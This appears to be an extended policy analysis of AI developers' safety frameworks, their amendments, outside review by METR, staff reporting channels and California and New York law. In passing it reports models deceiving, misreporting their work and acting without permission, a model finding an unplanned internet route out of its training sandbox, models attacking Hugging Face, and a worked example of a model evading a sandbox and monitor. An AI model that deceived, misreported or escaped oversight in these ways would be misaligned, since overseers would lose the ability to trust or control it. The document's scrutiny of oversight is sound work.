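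After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had promised to treat deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, and this was a better basis for a forecast. Someone who remembered the promise and saw the test results would have leaned towards predicting a delay. The release of GPT-6 Astra earlier in the month offered another clue. OpenAI released that model even though it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, but had judged it to be better aligned. With GPT-6.1, alignment got worse. Together, the two decisions suggest that OpenAI will accept some loss in its ability to monitor a model but not a model that behaves worse. Readers can use these decisions as precedents when predicting the next one, but nothing obliges OpenAI to follow them.

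The decision hurt OpenAI, but less than the headlines implied. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, two smaller GPT-6 models had just joined it, and the company published the system card for GPT-6.2 about seven weeks later. Commercial reasons also supported the decision, as well as safety ones. Jain described a trade-off in training between a model that gives up too easily and one that presses on without permission, and a business customer has little use for an assistant that misreports its own work. These facts don't make the decision less sensible, but they make it weak evidence that OpenAI would withhold a model that customers wanted and that was dangerous only to other people.

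### What the power to amend does to a forecast

Suppose a reader who knows a framework well predicts decisions correctly 90 percent of the time when the text stays the same, but only 50 percent of the time when the company changes a relevant part before deciding. If the company makes such a change before one decision in ten, the reader will be right 86 percent of the time overall (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5), a small drop from 90 percent.

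Companies have the most reason to change a rule when following it would be costly. Suppose they change the text before six out of ten costly decisions, and a reader predicts correctly 90 percent of the time when the text is unchanged but only 50 percent when it has changed. The reader will then be right about 66 percent of costly decisions (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5). These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. Readers can use a framework to predict routine decisions very well and still do poorly on the few they most want to foresee.

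A notice period would help the most. Anthropic only has to publish an amendment by the day it takes effect. If it had to give 90 days' notice, the insider exclusion of May 14, 2025 would have begun on August 12, and Opus 4 would have had to meet the old standard, wait, or go out under an openly declared exception. The delay should apply only to changes that loosen the rules, because companies need to be able to tighten them immediately, as OpenAI did in August 2026. Someone would have to decide which changes loosen the rules, and that isn't always obvious, as with the revised weapons threshold in version 3.3. A simpler alternative would be to judge each model by the rules in force when its training began, unless the newer rules are stricter.

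Redlines, which mark the changes between versions, let a patient reader find a deleted promise, as with the definition of ASL-4, but they don't alert anyone who isn't looking for it. They are also nearly useless for a complete rewrite, in which almost every line changes. Anthropic's updates page offers a redline beside versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 but none beside 3.0, the version that changed the most. For a rewrite, it would be more useful to list the old commitments and say whether the company had kept, changed or dropped each one.

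When a company explains why it amended its framework, readers can better foresee the next amendment. Anthropic's explanation for version 3.0, for example, implies that it will also drop other commitments if they prove unachievable for one company alone. Reasons also make inconsistency visible, because a company that has justified one change by the weakness of its tests will find it awkward to rely on the same tests later. Calling a change a "minor revision" gives readers neither benefit. But a company remains free to make the changes it proposes, even if it must publish good reasons well ahead and mark every change.

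The table sets each decision against the text in force at the time.

| Decision | What the text in force required | Would an informed reader have foreseen it? | What changed, or what caused the restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 without the promised warning tests for ASL-4 (May 2025) | Nothing on this point since October 2024 | Yes from the 2025 text, no from the 2023 text | The text |
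| Anthropic excludes more insiders from its security standard (May 2025) | Board approval and publication | No | The text, eight days before a launch |
| Anthropic drops its commitment to pause alone (February 2026) | Board approval and publication | No, although the old escape clause had already made a pause uncertain | The text |
| OpenAI restricts work on Astra (August 2026) | Extra safeguards during development for a model forecast to reach Critical | Mostly, but not which safeguards | A written threshold |
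| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and holds back its largest run (August 2026) | No pause after a security incident | No | The Hugging Face breach, then new requirements |
| OpenAI announces a rewrite of its framework (August 2026) | An update was expected before any model reached Critical | Yes, but not its content or its lateness | Conduct first, with the text to follow |
| OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level (September 2026) | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Not from the text alone | Neither; judgement under a standard |
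| OpenAI suspends work on its most capable models (September 20 to October 1, 2026) | No rule for this case in the framework | No, because the safety case was not public | A failed assumption in the safety case, then judgement |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | No threshold named; a 2025 promise to let deception block a launch | Partly, from that promise and the previous release | Judgement against an unpublished bar |

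## Can staff and outside reviewers challenge a decision?

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet a standard that the company hasn't published. A customer who wanted the model, or a critic who thought GPT-6 Astra should have failed too, had no rule to cite against OpenAI. Supporters of guided judgement think published reasons can serve in place of a rule, because a critic can look for mistakes in a company's explanation of why it considers a model safe enough. But the critic also needs to see the evidence, and someone with power over the decision has to be obliged to respond.

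### Safety cases

Engineers in dangerous industries often set out their reasons in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The engineers start with a claim about the system, present evidence for it, and explain why the evidence supports the claim. They also state the assumptions they are relying on.

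Suppose a company wants its engineers to use a new model to fix bugs, but worries that the model might send confidential code to an outside server. The company claims that this will happen less than once in ten years. It argues that two safeguards prevent it: a sandbox, meaning an isolated environment that blocks outside connections, and a monitor that stops the model when it notices an attempt to get out. From its tests, the company estimates that the model will make 100 attempts a year, that the sandbox will block 99 percent of them, and that the monitor will catch 95 percent. The expected number of leaks per year is then

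100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05,

or one leak in twenty years, which is within the limit.

This calculation assumes that the two safeguards fail independently. A critic might object that a model capable enough to find a hole in the sandbox will also be able to evade the monitor. If every attempt that beats the sandbox also escapes the monitor, the company should expect one leak a year, ten times its limit. The critic can raise this objection without running any tests, because the company wrote down its assumption. To defend the claim, the company would have to test the two safeguards together. The critic could also question the figure of 100 attempts, since a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

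A safety case doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and it uses "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk. Someone still has to decide what level of risk is unacceptable. The company in the example decided that one leak in ten years was acceptable, and a critic may think that is too many.

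In late September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines on building safety cases for training. They cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models by staff or customers, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI wants developers to avoid rewarding a model for cheating, to track whether it recognises tests, and to hide its step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders, so that it doesn't learn to evade monitoring of that reasoning. It also wants developers to use partly trained versions of the model to attack their own sandboxes, and to attack every service the model could reach, such as a stored copy of the web. Finally, it wants them to keep records that nobody can alter and to have a live alert system that calls a member of staff and automatically pauses the training run.

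An auditor could quickly check some of this, such as whether the records are in storage that allows no changes, but would have to judge whether a company has attacked its sandboxes hard enough. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because AI models become more complex in unexpected ways at each new level of capability. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought the guidelines would be a huge improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them, but wasn't sure they would be enough.

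By November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. They help outsiders only if the company publishes them in time. The company's safety case assumed that the model had no route to the internet. A critic who had known this before the September training run could have asked about lookups of internet addresses, which is the route the model found.

### What a Risk Report has to contain

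Anthropic publishes its reasoning in Risk Reports. Its policy requires it to name the threats it considers and explain how it chose them. For each model a report covers, the company gives its test results, other evidence about what the model can do and how it behaves, and the safeguards in place, and discusses how well those safeguards work. It then assesses the risk that remains from each threat and overall, and discusses whether it has crossed the thresholds in its policy. It also explains whether it believes the benefits justify the risks.

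Each report also covers the period since the last one. Anthropic has to describe noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed from its earlier description, and any goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it missed. It has to revisit decisions it made between reports to start using riskier models internally. Critics can therefore compare what Anthropic said it would do with what it later reports having done.

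The August 2026 report disclosed a gap that outsiders could not have found by testing Claude. Since May 2025, Anthropic had used filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that until April 2026 these filters didn't run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. The public learned of the gap about four months after it was closed, so nobody outside could have got Anthropic to close it sooner. Critics can still ask why it lasted eleven months and whether Anthropic now checks for similar gaps.

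The same blogger, thezvi, had doubted the value of the reports but came to think, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that Anthropic was candidly revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information. The praise depended on the company not silently leaving out the worst, which readers of the public version can't check.

Anthropic may redact a report for various reasons, including to comply with the law, protect intellectual property or privacy, and keep dangerous information from the public. Since July 2026, its policy has required it to disclose each redaction, and it aims to justify each one briefly. Readers therefore know that something has been removed, but they have to guess how important it is.

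### METR's review of the February report

An outside reviewer with access to private material can check claims that readers can't. Anthropic first tried this in October 2025, when it published Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for duties it might later have under its policy. Two other employees and METR reviewed the report, and Anthropic published the internal review and METR's. METR (2025) obtained further private evidence during its review, and both the report and METR's review went through several revisions.

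METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, shows in more detail what a reviewer can achieve. The review began on March 6, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a private supplement containing an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring whether AI research was speeding up, and the questions from the staff survey that was the section's main evidence. METR also used material from an earlier review, including answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version of another report. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft review on April 14, and the final review came out on May 8.

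Anthropic surveyed 16 employees on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so someone who put the chance at 40 percent would have given the same answer as someone who put it near zero. Five employees initially gave other answers. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

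METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on these employees, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It pointed out that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. Anthropic had also chosen to follow up with employees whose answers implied more risk. If it had questioned everyone, some of the reassuring answers might have changed too.

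METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because the model couldn't fully automate research. If AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction, progress could still accelerate massively. METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk of catastrophe was very low.

The clearest correction was a small one about one of the five employees, who had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to make this clear in a revised report. In anticipation of the revisions, METR removed one significant objection and one minor one from an updated version of its review. It kept its objections to the survey's size, answer options and framing, which no rewording could fix. In August, Anthropic estimated how much its research had accelerated, which addressed the gap in the February argument. It is unclear how much METR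 contributed to this change, because Anthropic had also been revising its definition of acceleration in response to other readers.

The review came too late to affect the release of Opus 4.6, which had been in public use for months. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because there had been no credible reports in that time of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR (2026) had reasoned similarly in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on the model. It agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low, but it found several supporting claims weak and would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

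A reviewer who reports before a release doesn't have this reassurance. METR found the February report's own evidence inadequate, so a review before the release might have led to a public disagreement while Anthropic could still hold the model back. METR would also have asked for much more evidence, and Anthropic might have supplied better evidence in response.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of this review. It didn't, and it made no redactions, but its power to veto makes the episode weaker evidence that a reviewer can freely criticise the company. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact sensitive information but not block publication.

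METR had already obtained better terms for a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and had no right to approve its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But until a company approved the use of its private information, it could withdraw without the public finding out. METR also acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected its choices. It contested relatively few redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment.

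METR runs on donations and accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. That access is harder to replace than money, because a reviewer that loses a client can look for another, but only Anthropic can let someone examine Anthropic's unreleased models.

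### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 for the November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR saw test scores for unreleased models and data on how Anthropic trains them, and conducted about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive, according to thezvi.

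In exchange, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from what METR published. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR admitted that the public would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal.

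The debate that followed shows how redactions can stop a critic from checking a conclusion. Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord argued that a one-time jump from an unusually large training run could explain part of the rise in test scores, so the underlying speedup was smaller than METR's twofold estimate. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic hadn't redacted. Ord could therefore be right about the scores and METR's conclusion could still hold, but he can't check because he can't see the rest of the evidence.

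Outsiders could still challenge the conclusion to some extent. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to check whether Anthropic had merely been catching up with its rivals, or had tuned its models to the tests less than they had. He expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it. This kind of check can support or weaken a conclusion, but it can't reveal a mistake in the hidden analysis.

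Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he said the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had decided correctly but was still weighing the decision.

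The safety argument is serious, since publishing instructions for accelerating AI research could be dangerous. But it supports hiding much the same passages as the commercial argument, so outsiders can't tell which mattered more. Under either argument, a second reviewer could still read the full report in confidence and tell the public whether METR had interpreted the evidence sensibly, without revealing how Anthropic had sped up its research.

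METR also publicly contradicted Anthropic. After comparing the public and private versions of the August Risk Report, it said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", KSL reports. Five days later, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated research. METR's work may have influenced that determination, but Anthropic had warned investors three days before METR published that it might soon meet the threshold, and McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR and Anthropic may instead have reached similar conclusions from the same data.

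### When Anthropic must get an outside review

Anthropic must commission an outside review of a Risk Report if the report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model, which is one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its automated-research threshold. A report is significantly redacted if someone reading only the public version couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report meets this definition. The Trust can also request a review of any Risk Report, though Anthropic may keep that review private.

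Executives can't avoid a review just by denying that a report is significantly redacted, because either the board or the Trust can find that it is. But the rule also requires a review only if Anthropic itself concludes that its model has crossed the threshold. If it wrongly concludes that a model is just below the threshold, it can publish a heavily redacted report without having to get a review, even though a reviewer might have caught the mistake. When METR reviewed the February and August reports, Anthropic hadn't concluded that any model had crossed the threshold, so the rule didn't require either review. Anthropic could stop seeking these extra reviews without breaking the rule.

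A compulsory review would have fairly strong terms. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, the people doing the work can't have close personal relationships with anyone there, and the Trust has to approve the choice of reviewer. Between them, the reviewers see the whole report, except for anything Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or preserve its legal rights. They also judge whether the public redactions are reasonable. METR (2026) had already tried this in its March review of the sabotage report. Apart from confidential information, reviewers can publish whatever they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

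Outside review is weak because it comes late and reviewers have no power over the decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report before Anthropic submits it to the board and the Trust. Anthropic sends it to reviewers within a week of that submission, and they then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing the outside review before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may require this later, but reviewers still couldn't delay a model.

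About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The check doesn't cover whether the resulting decisions were good, so it has the same limitation that Power found in audits of paperwork.

### What employees can see and report

Employees can learn about a problem long before outside reviewers. At Anthropic, at least 200 employees receive the complete Risk Report, and all staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. All regular-clearance staff were supposed to get the full report until July 2026, when Anthropic narrowed access because some information was very sensitive and the company was growing. Staff can criticise the reports, and the board and the Trust receive this feedback along with the executives' decision. At OpenAI, employees can ask for a summary.

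Anthropic's employees can report suspected violations of the company's policy anonymously or under their own names. They have a choice of at least two recipients, the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, one of the recipients must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any violation it confirms and give the board quarterly updates. It must tell the board promptly about a confirmed violation that poses a material safety risk, and it may also tell the public.

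Anthropic promises to protect people who make these reports from retaliation. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people from criticising a company, in a way that could discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. If an agreement contains a non-disparagement clause, the employee may disclose that the clause exists. These are promises by the employer, so an employee who thinks Anthropic has broken them may need a whistleblower law to get an outside remedy. The promises also don't release anyone from a duty of confidentiality, so an employee could say publicly that she considers a model unsafe but might not be free to reveal the test result that convinced her.

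The reporting channel works best for violations of a definite rule. If Anthropic published a Risk Report two months late, an employee could report it, and the investigator would only have to check the publication date. If the company published on time but an employee thought its argument for releasing a model was poor, she would struggle to show that the executives broke the policy, because they have the authority to decide whether the argument is adequate. She could send critical feedback instead, which the board and the Trust would receive, but they wouldn't normally have to act on it.

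The clearest known case of staff concerns changing a decision is OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, reported that the company scrapped the release over safety concerns researchers raised during internal testing. This shows that testers' concerns can reach decision-makers and persuade them. It is weaker evidence that staff can overturn a decision, because nothing in the account suggests that OpenAI's leaders wanted to release the model over the researchers' objections. Sam Altman described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business.

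Other cases are less encouraging. OpenAI's leaders released a GPT-4o update that flattered users despite evidence that expert testers were uneasy about it. In the summer of 2026, the staff who noticed suspicious activity before the Hugging Face attack became public advised against stopping it. A reporting channel wouldn't have helped in that case, because those staff didn't think they had anything to report.

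### Evaluators inside the company

An outsider who works inside the company might notice problems that its own staff overlook or have grown used to. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to take in embedded evaluators, independent people with employee-like access. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic had begun working with some by November, and Amodei wanted the law to require them. Altman had also supported the idea. Amodei had named METR as a suitable evaluator, but McCandlish said that METR's eleven-week assessment was separate from this programme.

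In shorter placements, evaluators have tested companies' systems as well as reading documents. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents. In October, METR described a similar exercise at OpenAI by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities that a reviewer would have missed by only confirming that the companies had monitoring systems.

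Embedded evaluators could also solve the timing problem, since they can examine a model before its release and ask questions while staff are still choosing the tests. But employee-like access doesn't by itself give them more power than employees have. An evaluator who thinks a training run is unsafe needs to know who must answer the objection, how quickly, and whether the evaluator may publish it if the developer continues the run. Without such terms, an embedded evaluator may know far more than an outside critic and still be unable to change the decision.

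The table scores each channel on the four conditions for contestability.

| Channel | Knowledge | Evidence | Forum | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety cases for training | Partly; the public learned of the September assumptions after one failed | Little for outsiders | None for outsiders | None for outsiders |
| Anthropic's public Risk Reports | Yes, though often after the decision | Partly; the company discloses its redactions | None for ordinary readers | None guaranteed |
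| METR's reviews of Anthropic | Yes, but so far mostly after release | Much of it for METR, far less for the public | Weak; Anthropic discusses drafts but nobody has to rule on an objection | Corrections to a report; no power to stop a model |
| Anthropic's staff channels | Yes, sometimes before release | Full reports for at least 200 people | Yes for suspected violations; only feedback on poor judgement | Corrective action for violations, decided by the company |
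| Embedded evaluators | Potentially before release | Potentially as much as employees see | Depends on their terms | No power to stop a model from access alone |

METR already calls an issue "critical" if it is severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with a report's main conclusion. Anthropic's policy attaches no consequence to such a finding, so the company could release the model the same day METR published it. Anthropic could change this without giving METR a veto. Its board and the Trust already have to approve a Risk Report when marginal risk plays a major role, and the policy could require the same approval when a reviewer raises a critical objection before release. METR might then hesitate to call an objection critical, because that could delay a product and strain a relationship METR depends on. But if METR did call an objection critical, the two executives could no longer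 dismiss it on their own.

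## Can regulators and courts hold a company to its own framework?

METR can object to a Risk Report, but only Anthropic can decide to hold a model back. Governments can do more by turning a company's promises into legal duties. A California law has done this since January 1, 2026, and a similar law in New York takes effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union relies on a code of practice that companies choose to sign.

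### From promise to legal duty

Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the state's attorney general can sue a company for up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own safety framework. The law's main duties apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident, for example by helping someone make a weapon or by carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight.

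Under SB 53, the company still decides what its framework contains. It has to describe how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the internal use of models, but the law sets no thresholds and prescribes no safeguards. An analysis for the California State Assembly confirms that the bill has no particular standards for these disclosures. SB 53 therefore gives a cautious lawyer a reason to weaken an ambitious framework. A company that promises to consult outside experts before every release risks a penalty if it skips them once, but it can avoid that risk by saying only that it "may" consult them.

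Companies can also change their frameworks whenever they like. After a material change, SB 53 gives them 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. Suppose a company drops a safeguard on March 1, releases a model on March 2 and publishes the change on March 30. On a straightforward reading, it has met the deadline, although its customers spent most of March relying on a text that no longer applied. Anthropic's policy is stricter and allows no such delay.

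SB 53 does more to preserve evidence. A company may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator can later ask for it. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Officials can learn from these summaries about a dangerous model that only employees use, but the summaries are exempt from public records requests.

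Employees responsible for the risk of serious safety incidents can report a violation to the attorney general or a federal authority. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them, and they can sue if it punishes them. If an employee shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, for example, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. This protects the people most likely to know that a company has broken its framework. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

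Members of the public can't sue a developer for breaking its framework, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). They can report a serious incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but the office doesn't have to review their reports, only those from developers.

### New York and the European Union

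The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of SB 53, including the duty to comply and the 30 days for publishing changes, but is somewhat more demanding. Companies must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject and must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A second violation can cost $3 million. New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, for example requiring companies to submit their frameworks to it. But the act has no whistleblower section and expressly rules out private lawsuits. The governor signed it in December 2025 and the amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

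The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. One way for a provider to show that it does this is to sign the code of practice and keep a framework under it. The European Commission enforces the Act and has been able to fine these providers since August 2026. It can also require them to restrict or withdraw a model, a power that neither state law gives its attorney general.

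| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a framework | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk |
| Must they follow it? | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a means of meeting the AI Act |
| Changes | Yearly review; publication with reasons within 30 days of a material change | Same | Regular assessment; OpenAI promises one at least every 12 months |
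| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general; a state office handles filings | European Commission, under the AI Act |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Whistleblowers | Protection and a right to sue | No section of its own | EU whistleblower directive |
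| Can the public sue under it? | No | No | No |
| In force in December 2026? | Yes | No | Yes |

For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million in Europe and $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. SB 53 doesn't define how to count violations, so a company that used a model for 50 days without a required safeguard might have committed one violation or 50. Even a $50 million fine could be less than such a company would lose by delaying an important product. It may worry more about an investigation, with officials reading its internal messages, than about the fine.

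Both state laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). SB 53 itself does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### One document for the law and another for the company

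OpenAI responded to these laws by writing a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026. It is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the European code. OpenAI (2026) explained that the older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices beyond what the law requires, while the new document applied the relevant parts of it to specific legal duties. Anthropic also keeps a compliance framework for regulators alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains its voluntary statement of what it considers good practice.

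There are sensible reasons for the split. SB 53 covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, so it would not cover an equally dangerous model trained with less. The Preparedness Framework has no such limit. A company might also stop experimenting with ambitious promises if it risked a fine for each one that proved unworkable.

Neither document is uniformly weaker than the other. An attack on a hospital network that killed 100 patients would count as severe harm under OpenAI's legal document, but would fall far short of the thousands of deaths described in the Preparedness Framework. Although OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, its legal document lists "harmful manipulation" as a systemic risk. However, OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory, sets no levels for it, and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand.

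| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks; biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons; manipulation; loss of control |
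| Models used only internally | Significant agents that substantially advance what AI can do | "In some cases", for risks from models getting around oversight |
| Second-highest cyber level | Safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | "Appropriate" safeguards |
| Highest cyber level | Halt development until safeguards are specified | No automatic halt; no deployment while the remaining risk is unacceptable |

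OpenAI's legal document is weakest on the company's internal use of its own models. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from such use, and gives models that circumvent oversight as one example. For internal use, OpenAI's document covers only that risk, and only in some cases. California's attorney general could argue that this is too narrow to comply with the law.

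The document OpenAI designated as its legal framework also lacks the Preparedness Framework's halt clause, even though the two describe the highest cyber level in almost the same words. If OpenAI developed a model at that level without first specifying safeguards, it would break the Preparedness Framework, but it isn't clear that it would break the law. OpenAI could argue that the Preparedness Framework isn't its legal framework. The state could answer that SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, and that the Preparedness Framework fits this definition whatever OpenAI calls it. OpenAI's statement that the two documents "together describe" its practices would help the state. The state could also use the ban on misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, which isn't limited to the official framework.

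I think the state has the better argument, but a company planning a release can't know whether a judge would agree.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 began about five weeks after the law took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) for a new coding model, the first it treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but it couldn't rule it out because the model had passed the warning scores on all three of its cyber tests. It therefore applied its safeguards against misuse as a precaution. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of leaving out a different safeguard that the High level required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

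The dispute is about one row of a table in the Preparedness Framework. One column requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model at the High level, with no other condition. These safeguards would protect OpenAI from the model's own misbehaviour while staff use it widely. The column beside it describes the danger that a model skilled at hacking could get past the sandboxes and monitoring that constrain it. But that description begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

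The Midas Project read the requirement literally, so a High rating for cybersecurity was enough to trigger it. OpenAI read the two columns together and concluded that the safeguards were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy. In the system card, it said it had recently realised that its wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify its intended meaning in a future version. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

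The Midas Project's reading fits the wording better. The entry just above the disputed requirement applies only "for external deployment", so OpenAI could have put a condition about autonomy in this one, but it didn't. AI Lab Watch had read it the same way well before the dispute, though it added "probably". Another table in OpenAI's framework lists a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that is High in any category. But that report is listed in the row about long-range autonomy, under the heading "Potential response", so either side could cite the table.

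OpenAI has a better argument about the purpose. A model that can hack but loses track of its plan after an hour is unlikely to escape anyone's control, much as Fuller's military truck wouldn't disturb anyone in the park. This argument works only if the model lacks autonomy, and OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for that. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project objected that an earlier and less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI had treated doubt about the model's hacking ability as a reason to add safeguards, but it didn't do the same with doubt about autonomy, and a reader couldn't have predicted that difference from the table.

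If the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI probably broke its framework. The company monitored all internal use of its coding models through its standard tools, but checked the activity only afterwards. It acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

A court might not accept good intentions as a defence for breaking a framework. SB 53 excuses misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but this exception doesn't cover violations of the framework. OpenAI's sincere belief about what it had meant by its framework could therefore excuse a misleading statement about its compliance, but the company could still be liable for the violation. The penalty would depend on how severe the violation was.

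Only the attorney general could have taken these arguments to court. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law but would not confirm or deny an investigation, and it has announced no action over the complaint. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The Midas Project could find the clause, interpret it and publicise its case, but it could not force an answer. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, complained that SB 53 requires companies only to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

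The same complaint would be harder to make now, because OpenAI's legal document doesn't contain the disputed requirement. In July, critics made a similar argument about the models that attacked Hugging Face. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that one of the models seemed to meet the Critical definition for cybersecurity, and asked whether OpenAI would put Critical safeguards in place before continuing. He was relying on the halt clause, which, like the disputed requirement, appears only in the voluntary document.

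### Older laws and a binding agreement

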